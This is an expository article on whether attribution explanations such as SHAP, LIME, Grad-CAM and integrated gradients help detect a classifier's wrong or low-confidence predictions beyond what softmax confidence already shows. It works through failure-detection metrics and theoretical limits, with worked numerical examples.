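# Do explanations reveal when a model is wrong? Tests on misclassified and low-confidence predictions

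## What would it mean for an explanation to reveal a failure?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. Its most common tools are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. These explanations are usually attributions, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a table column) by how much it contributed to the model's output. An attribution drawn over an image is called a heatmap or saliency map.

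One reason to want explanations is that they might reveal a model's mistakes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mammogram in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A radiologist who learns that a model based its cancer diagnosis on tissue that also looks cancerous to the radiologist will probably trust the diagnosis. If the important tissue had no link with cancer, the radiologist might dismiss the model. This only works if a person or a program can tell explanations of wrong predictions from explanations of right ones.

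### Confidence, margin and four kinds of case

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into "wolf" and "husky". A neural network does this by computing a raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. For class $c$ with logit $z_c$,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest softmax probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, fairly modest differences between them produce near-certainty.

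Other systems make yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. For example, a disease detector might flag any case that scores above 0.3. The natural measure of confidence here is the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold. A case that scores 0.32 is flagged with a margin of only 0.02, compared with 0.6 for a case that scores 0.9.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Calibration is different from ranking right predictions above wrong ones, and Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers studying uncertainty often mix the two. A classifier that used its overall accuracy as the confidence for every prediction would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking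 out errors. Squaring all the confidence scores of a calibrated model would spoil its calibration without changing the ranking.

Suppose a model makes three correct predictions, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. A hospital or bank using the model sends every prediction below 0.65 to a human reviewer. The reviewer gets the error at 0.5, as intended, but also spends time on the correct prediction at 0.6. The error at 0.7 passes without review, as do the correct predictions at 0.9 and 0.8. An explanation would be most useful for the error at 0.7, because its confidence is too high to trigger a review. It could also save work by clearing the prediction at 0.6. It would add little to the detection of the error at 0.5, because the reviewer already has that case.

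### Four ways to compute an explanation

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the class score with respect to each input feature: how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can go wrong with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ away from 0 produced the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (for images, often a black picture) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input $x$:

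$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Several proofs identify this formula as the only one with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance.

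Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image and so keep a rough record of where each pattern occurs. It uses the last of these layers, which in the networks studied holds a stack of 14 × 14 grids, one per filter. For a chosen class, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid, which gives one weight per filter. It then adds the grids together using these weights, keeps only the positive part, and stretches the result over the photograph as a blurry patch of colour. Because the user picks the class, they can draw one map for the class the network predicted and another for the correct class.

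LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It divides the input into recognisable pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and generates thousands of variants with some pieces missing. It then runs the model on each variant and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the original.

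SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average output when no feature is known, then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change that follows. The credit usually depends on the order, so the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the average output and the actual one. Going through every order is impractical with more than a handful of features, so practical versions use sampling or a weighted regression much like LIME's.

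These methods can give different results without any of them being broken. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, the variable that sets the minimum, while averaging over orderings of the variables assigns half to each. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. All the methods take a model, an input and a class, and none receives the true label.

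### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but judging faithfulness that way would require already understanding the model, and a person who did would not need the explanation.

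Researchers therefore estimate faithfulness indirectly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of tests. Perturbation tests remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and check whether the model's output degrades. Localisation tests use data with a decisive feature in a known location, and measure how well the attribution overlaps with it. The two can give different results for the same explanation.

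A faithful explanation can make a good model look wrong. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model corrects the reading for the patient's age. Changing the age while keeping the reading fixed therefore changes the output, and LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP can all give age a non-zero score. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may conclude that the model is wrong, even though the correction makes it more accurate. Statisticians call a variable like this a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues consider it a failing of the methods that they highlight suppressors, and conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to confirm or reject a decision.

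An unfaithful explanation can also look right. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, and it produces crisp outlines of the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, until no learned weights remained. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change.

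There is some dispute about how much this test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built to remove the confounding factors. This weakens the case for rejecting the method for every task. Judging a map by its looks is still unreliable, because on the original networks a convincing outline of a bird appeared whether or not the network could recognise birds.

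An explanation can reveal errors without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reflect nothing about how the model works, yet a user who distrusts predictions with highlighted punctuation would catch every error. A test of error detection is therefore not a test of faithfulness, or vice versa.

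More faithful explanations do not always help people predict a model's decisions either. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from heatmaps that overlapped with the region that determined each decision by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did not drop further between 70% and 55%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive.

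### Flagging an error, accounting for it, and finding a defect

People who recommend explanations as a safeguard may mean different things. One claim is that an explanation flags an individual wrong prediction before anyone knows the true answer. Another is that it shows why an error happened once somebody has found it. A third is that explanations expose a systematic defect, such as reliance on a feature that will be missing when the model is in use. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

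An explanation can account for a mistake without flagging it, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top class for a photograph of an acoustic guitar. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the confusion easy to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the classifier more, since it was not behaving unreasonably. That is fair enough when the mistake is already known, but a person who did not know the answer would have seen a sensible explanation and received no warning. The network's confidence of 0.32 was a much better hint that the prediction might be wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues mapped the evidence for both the predicted and the correct class in errors made by the image classifier VGG-16, and likewise noticed that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

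Finding a defect in a model is different again, because the defect also affects correct predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, and 10 of the 27 trusted it. After seeing explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped people find the defect, but snow was the reason for the correct "wolf" predictions as well as the incorrect one. A heatmap centred on snow therefore shows that the model is flawed without showing which of its predictions are wrong.

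The same paper describes a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. But because 94% of its predictions on the held-out data were correct, a reader who rejected every one that relied on a header word would have rejected many correct predictions.

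Sometimes a model's defect does explain individual errors. Grad-CAM maps showed that a doctor-or-nurse classifier built by Selvaraju and colleagues relied on faces and hairstyles, and the classifier had labelled several female doctors as nurses. After they balanced the training images by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Even here, the maps helped to repair the model rather than to catch individual mistakes.

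### How to score a failure detector

The claim that explanations can flag individual errors is the easiest to quantify. A failure detector scores every prediction without using the true labels, and a good one gives correct predictions higher scores than incorrect ones. The score can be the model's confidence or something computed from an explanation, such as how tightly a heatmap concentrates on the object.

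The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, here called error AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five predictions from earlier form six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct predictions at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above both wrong ones, so four pairs are in the right order. The correct prediction at 0.6 scores above the wrong one at 0.5 but below the one at 0.7, which brings the total to five of six pairs and the error AUROC to 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

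Error AUROC doesn't account for how common errors are, so it can make a detector look better than it is. If 17 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, a detector that catches 14 of them but also flags 5% of the correct predictions raises 49 false alarms.

A risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use such scores. It shows the error rate among the predictions that remain (the risk) as the system keeps a larger share of them (the coverage), starting with the highest scores. For the same five predictions:

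| Predictions kept | Lowest confidence kept | Wrong among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 |

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking of these five predictions would give 0.13, not zero, because the classifier still gets two of the five wrong.

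Jaeger and colleagues prefer this area to error AUROC because it reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. Their example is ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. On two standard sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a better error AUROC than a variant of softmax confidence that averages many runs with random parts of the network switched off. This averaging also makes the classifier more accurate, and the variant had the better area under the risk-coverage curve on both sets.

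The most important measure for explanations is the gain over confidence. To calculate it, researchers fit one detector using only the model's confidence and another using confidence plus the explanation score, then compare the two on held-out cases. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applies this test to heatmaps for X-ray images. Suppose an explanation score ranked the five predictions in the same order as confidence does. It would reach a respectable 0.83 on its own, but its gain would be zero. If the score were instead low enough for the confident error at 0.7 to push that prediction below the correct one at 0.6, all six pairs would be in order and the gain would be 0.17.

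### Why confidence is the baseline

Confidence is a serious competitor to explanations because it requires no extra computation and can rank predictions usefully, even when its values are misleading. In the mid-2010s, many researchers had good reason to regard softmax probabilities as misleading. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Confidence still helped separate correct predictions from errors, with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on photographs in 10 classes, 0.87 on photographs in 100 classes and 0.82 on film reviews.

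The wrong predictions on the three image sets had average confidence of 86%, 80% and 66%, which is far too high if confidence is read as the probability of being right. The ranking worked because the right predictions had even higher confidence. Many errors still had high confidence, and Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their result as a baseline they hoped others would surpass.

Softmax confidence has proved hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research communities on six image datasets, including blurred or otherwise corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. No method did better across all of these conditions. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did better mainly when the new images were unrelated to the original task. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced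 score that consistently beat softmax on medical images, where error AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes maximum softmax probability as the best standard score, though it relies on earlier work for that claim. Neither the Jaeger benchmark nor the medical one tested scores derived from attributions, so they don't show how explanations would compare with softmax.

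Rounding can also make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax values to exactly 1, which turns distinct scores into ties. For one modern image classifier on the 10-class photographs, error AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. An explanation score that appeared to improve the 32-bit baseline by several points might only be breaking those ties.

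## Why should an explanation change when the prediction is wrong?

People who use explanations to catch errors usually assume that when a model gets a case wrong, it has probably relied on the wrong part of the input. Chapagai and colleagues say this assumption is behind showing doctors a heatmap beside each prediction. The classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow fits this assumption.

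But the explanation may not change when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a classifier confidently reports a nodule on a chest X-ray, but the round shadow is a blood vessel seen end-on. The model was confident because the shadow is strong evidence for a nodule, so the heatmap highlights the shadow, as it would for a real nodule. Chapagai and colleagues take this view of confident false positives. They also point out that the label is sometimes wrong. The labels at one of their hospitals came from automated searches of radiology reports, so some "false positives" there are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their explanations look right because the predictions are correct.

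Correct predictions can also rest on features that seem irrelevant, like the patient's age in the blood-pressure example. Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ has no statistical relation to the target $y$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $y$ exactly. In photographs, lighting or weather can act like $x_2$.

The intuition therefore holds only for some errors, depending on why the model fails. Explanations also have limits that apply whatever the cause of the error.

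### Explanations are blind to the label

If two patients have identical X-rays but only one has cancer, a model that predicts cancer for both is right once and wrong once. An attribution method computes a heatmap from the image, the model and the predicted class, which are the same for both patients, so it produces the same heatmap twice. LIME and some versions of SHAP use random sampling and might give slightly different results, but the differences would be unrelated to who has cancer.

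In symbols, let $E = e(x, f)$ be an explanation computed from the input $x$ and the model $f$. Then

$$P(\text{error} \mid x, f, E) = P(\text{error} \mid x, f)$$

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a corresponding result about people. An explanation can help someone work out what the model will predict, but once they have seen the prediction, it can't help them judge whether the prediction is correct unless they know something about the task. The paper's example is an alien who understands no human language and is sorting texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but can't tell whether the association is right.

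At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues consider tasks where people already know the answer, such as recognising everyday objects. In these tasks, a person can spot an error by comparing the prediction with their own answer, and doesn't need an explanation.

Error detection is still possible when an explanation is computed without the true label. The explanation just contains no information about that label beyond what is already in the input and the model. Identical inputs with different labels are rare, and a photograph often contains everything needed to determine its label. In that case, a good enough score computed from the photograph could identify every error, although anyone who had such a score could also use it to build a better classifier.

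### The best possible ranking

How well could a score computed from the input do? Let $c(x)$ be the true probability that the model's prediction is correct, given the input $x$. Take two independent cases for which this probability is $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$. Error AUROC only counts pairs in which one prediction is correct and the other is wrong. The chance that the first prediction is the correct one of the pair is $a(1-b)$, and the chance of the reverse is $b(1-a)$. The difference is

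$$a(1-b) - b(1-a) = a - b > 0$$

So the first case should always get the higher score. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the chances are 0.36 and 0.06. The same holds for every pair, so ranking cases by $c(x)$ gives the highest error AUROC that any score computed from the input can reach. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* contains the stronger result that no other score does better at any false-alarm rate, which follows from a classical theorem about statistical tests. This limit applies to the concentration of a heatmap, its stability, the disagreement between two explanation methods, and any combination of these with confidence.

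To see what the limit implies, suppose a disease detector flags three kinds of X-ray equally often. Its flags are right 90% of the time on X-rays with a large shadow, 60% on those with a small shadow, and 30% on those with a pacemaker, which the detector tends to mistake for disease. Nothing else in the images helps tell right flags from wrong ones. The table compares four ways of scoring the flags.

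| Score | Large shadow | Small shadow | Pacemaker | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Overconfident, correct order | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Calibrated, same score for two kinds | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Small shadow and pacemaker reversed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The overconfident score is badly calibrated, but it already ranks the cases as well as possible, so no explanation could improve on its 0.78. The maximum is below 1 because one flag in ten is wrong even when there is a large shadow, and nothing in the image shows which flags are wrong.

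A heatmap could improve the calibrated score more. Flags that score 0.45 are right 45% of the time on average, but they include both small shadows and pacemakers. A heatmap that highlighted the pacemakers would separate the two and raise the error AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the loss from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. The paper found grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, notably when the data differed from the training data.

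When confidence puts cases in the wrong order, as in the last row, an explanation could gain up to 0.14. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures this fault as ranking error, the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong predictions. If the hospital keeps two thirds of the flags, the best choice is the two kinds with shadows, which together are right 75% of the time. The reversed score instead keeps the large shadows and the pacemakers, which together are right 60% of the time, so the ranking error is 15 percentage points.

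Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't fix the ranking problem. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same constant before the softmax. With several classes this can reorder a few cases, but on photographs in 100 classes it improved calibration and left the ranking problem largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the problem most. Explanations are therefore not the only candidates for catching errors that confidence misses.

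If confidence did order cases by $c(x)$, it would be the only quantity computed from the input that we needed to decide which predictions to accept. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines a "proper uncertainty score" as a single number that is sufficient for the best accept-or-reject rule, and gives two algorithms for learning one from examples. The case for explanations depends on how far real confidence scores fall short of such a score.

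### Where confidence leaves room

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study models trained to predict another model's losses in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*. Such a loss predictor can beat the original model's own estimate only if the original model's probabilities are systematically off for some group of inputs that the loss predictor can identify. The pacemaker images are such a group, since their calibrated score is 0.45 but only 30% of the flags are right. Anyone who discovers this can also correct the confidence for images with pacemakers, after which the heatmap adds nothing more. The theorem concerns the size of the expected loss in two-class problems, so it also covers plain overconfidence, which does not worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence.

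Confidence discards a lot of information. The image classifier ViT-B/16 represents each picture as 768 numbers before its final layer. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, for any given picture, softmax confidence responds to small changes along only one direction in this space and is locally flat along the other 767.

Most of the information that confidence discards may be useless for spotting errors. Shin and Kim tried scores based on how far a picture's internal features are from those of the training pictures. Comparing each picture only with the class the model had predicted, instead of with all classes, improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. When they combined the score with confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already reflected most of the same information. Their final detector, which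 measures features that the class boundaries leave out, also helped less when confidence was already good. It gained 0.42 points on one trained version of ViT-B/16 and 0.08 on another whose confidence ranked errors better. These scores are distances between features rather than attributions, but an attribution score would also have to add information that confidence doesn't already reflect.

The ceiling does not apply to a detector that has information from outside the input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier and also has the patient's medical history and a doctor's observations. These may show that the model is wrong when the X-ray alone could not.

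People often have such outside knowledge, and they make imperfect use of the information they are given. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reader who has every input feature and the model's prediction, and who knows how these relate to the truth. An explanation can't improve this reader's decisions, because it only reprocesses what they already have. Decision theorists call such a signal a garbling. Radiologists don't read images perfectly, so a heatmap might draw their attention to something they had missed.

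Guo and colleagues used hospital data that included chest X-rays to estimate how much a biopsy decision could improve. Ideal use of the features raised the expected score by about 0.12, making it roughly a quarter higher than the score from making the same decision for every patient. LIME and SHAP explanations alone provided much less of this benefit, and less than examples of similar patients did. To get the full benefit, a reader would still have to get most of the information from the features.

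Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that can make an explanation useful to a reader: which features should matter, and which way they should push the prediction. Both can mislead. For example, they first say the word "Chicago" obviously shouldn't identify a fake hotel review, but later explain that it does because the fake reviews in the dataset were about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend not to name specific streets or neighbourhoods.

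### Attributions add up to the score

Many attributions have a direct mathematical link to the score they explain, so parts of them restate confidence. Integrated gradients and SHAP values, for example, add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. This property is called completeness. For integrated gradients, it holds because the attributions together capture the whole change in output along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

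$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the baseline output is 0.1, attributions add up to 0.8 for an output of 0.9 and to 0.5 for an output of 0.6. The total therefore ranks cases in the same order as the output, and adding it to a detector that already uses the output provides no new information. But the total doesn't show how the evidence is divided among features. Contributions of 5 and −3 have the same sum as 2 and 0, but in the first pair the features push the output in opposite directions. Such a conflict could in principle help to flag errors.

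Some image classifiers have a similar identity for heatmaps. Suppose the last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids $A_k$, each with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The network averages each grid to a single number, multiplies the averages by weights $w_{kc}$ for class $c$, and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

The class activation map applies the same weights before averaging:

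$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc} A_k(u,v)$$

Adding up the map over all positions gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW(z_c - b_c)$$

For these networks, Grad-CAM is the positive part of this map, up to a constant factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map spatially rearranges the evidence already in the score and does not measure the decision independently.

On a 2 × 2 grid, where $HW = 4$, one image might have all its evidence in one corner, with map values (8, 0, 0, 0), and another might have it spread evenly, with values (2, 2, 2, 2). Both maps add up to 8, so both scores are 2 above the bias. If the bias and the scores for the other classes are also the same, the two predictions have the same confidence. The maps then differ only in where the evidence is, so any extra information about whether the prediction is right must come from its location.

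The concentration of an explanation map can help identify wrong predictions beyond what confidence shows only if, among predictions with similar confidence, concentrated maps accompany correct answers more or less often than spread-out maps do. We can't tell from the algebra whether this is the case, although Chapagai and colleagues found that on chest X-rays, a map's location added almost nothing to confidence for identifying errors.

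The identity doesn't apply to a vision transformer without the averaging step. It can also fail for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, so a full map of (10, −2, 0, 0), which again adds up to 8, would become (10, 0, 0, 0). Rescaling every heatmap so that its brightest point has full colour can also hide the total. Maps of (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0) then look identical, although the first score is 2 above the bias and the second only 0.2.

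### Explaining a probability or a raw score

The strength of a gradient-based map also depends on which output it explains. In a two-class model with a single logit $z$ and probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If two images have the same logit gradients, the map for the uncertain prediction is about 25 times as strong as the map for the confident one. A detector that uses the overall strength of such maps therefore partly measures confidence. A reader who takes a faint map as a warning would distrust the most confident predictions.

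With more than two classes, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 for the explained class and 0 for the others. The explained class's own gradient again has the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) also notes. The terms for the other classes vanish too as $p_c$ approaches 1, because their probabilities approach 0.

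*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the image classifier ResNet-18 correctly classified a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. A Grad-CAM map of the probability did not highlight the animal, but a map of the logit did. Someone who saw only the first map might have rejected the correct prediction.

Switching to logits creates a different problem, because a logit map shows what raises the score for one class even if the same pixels raise the scores for other classes just as much. In another picture from the same paper, the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted a boxer dog, while the probability map focused on the cat.

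Lerma and Lucas show that if a network adds the same quantity $t(x)$ to every logit, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $t$. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions, including the same mistakes, with identical confidence, while their logit heatmaps look completely different.

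## What happens to explanations when the model is unsure?

A model can have low confidence in a prediction because the input is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. One way to tell them apart is to train several models and compare their outputs. If two models both give a class a probability of 0.5, that suggests the input is ambiguous. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the training data evidently wasn't enough to determine the answer.

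In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations of uncertain predictions deserve less trust. Such a prediction may depend heavily on chance aspects of training, such as the network's random initial weights, which then affect the explanation too. If so, an unstable explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. This warning would be most useful if unstable explanations also accompanied confident errors.

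### Rerunning SHAP on the same prediction

SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown with values from a background sample of other cases. Different samples can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each case, with 100 background rows per run, using four datasets on income, diabetes and credit. For each pair of runs, they compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of the three highest-ranked features:

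$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This distance is 0 if the sets are identical, 0.5 if they differ in one feature, and 1 if they share no features. Hwang and colleagues also compared the full rankings. For reference, they randomly perturbed a common ranking to varying degrees and measured how much the resulting rankings disagreed.

They then separated "certain" predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, from "uncertain" ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of uncertain predictions usually varied more, but those of certain predictions sometimes varied about as much as the randomly perturbed rankings, or more. For several types of model on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, explanations of certain predictions could vary more than those of uncertain ones.

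The model predicted a 0.94 probability that one loan applicant in the German Credit dataset was a bad risk. Over the five runs, the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh among 16 features, and no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was unusual, since for the median case in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

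The threshold is also easier to exceed than it sounds. For the top three features in German Credit, it was a distance of 0.298, so replacing one feature was enough to exceed it. A change in the most important feature is more serious. With FT-Transformer, a neural network, the top feature changed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but only 4% on German Credit and 6% on the diabetes data. These percentages cover predictions at all confidence levels.

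Hwang and colleagues suggest that explanations of confident predictions are unstable because the attributions may be small and nearly equal, so that modest fluctuations reorder them. For example, suppose that few borrowers default and a model's average predicted probability of default is 0.07. A borrower with a prediction of 0.03 is 0.04 below this average, and SHAP might divide the difference into −0.012, −0.010, −0.009 and −0.009. Another borrower, with a prediction of 0.5, might get 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01. If each value can shift by 0.002 between runs, the first borrower's most important feature can become one of the least important, while the second borrower's ranking can't change. The first prediction is confident because it is far from 0.5, but it is close to the average, which leaves only a small difference to divide among the features.

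This explanation is tentative, because Hwang and colleagues looked at average attributions rather than the gaps within individual explanations. If it is right, an unstable ranking may only mean the attributions are small. Some of the instability also disappears with more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features for FT-Transformer changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. The model made the same predictions, and therefore the same errors, in both cases.

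### Adding noise to the input

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with data on wine quality, bean varieties and rice varieties. They used random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance across the trees. They sorted the cases into thirds by uncertainty, took 50 from each third and added random noise to the features. In all three datasets, SHAP rankings changed by far the most in the most uncertain third.

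They also discarded the more uncertain half of a larger set of noisy cases. They compared the original and noisy explanations using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. Discarding the uncertain cases raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.94 for beans, but only from 0.74 to 0.78 for wine. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, it fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

In two-class problems, the variance across trees may measure little more than confidence. If each tree votes either 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of them votes 1, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on $p$. It is 0.09 when nine trees in ten agree and 0.25 when they are evenly split. Real trees can also give fractional outputs, so the match isn't exact. Still, the results for wine and rice largely show that noise easily disturbs the explanations of low-confidence predictions. A user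 who can see the confidence could have predicted this instability without computing an explanation.

### Are explanations of uncertain predictions less faithful?

A stable explanation can still misrepresent the model, so Mikriukov and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They replaced up to five of the highest-ranked features with their median values in the training data and measured how much the model's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, changed. They used log-odds because probabilities hardly change near 0 and 1. A drop in log-odds from 5 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953, whereas an equal drop from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27.

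The output moved much further for predictions with low uncertainty. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that SHAP identifies the important features more faithfully for these predictions, but the same result could appear if all the explanations were equally faithful. For example, a model might compute its log-odds by adding the contributions of two features, which are 3 and 1 for a confident prediction and 0.3 and −0.1 for an uncertain one. An attribution method that reports these numbers is exactly right both times, yet removing the top feature moves the log-odds by 3 for the confident prediction and by only 0.3 for the uncertain one.

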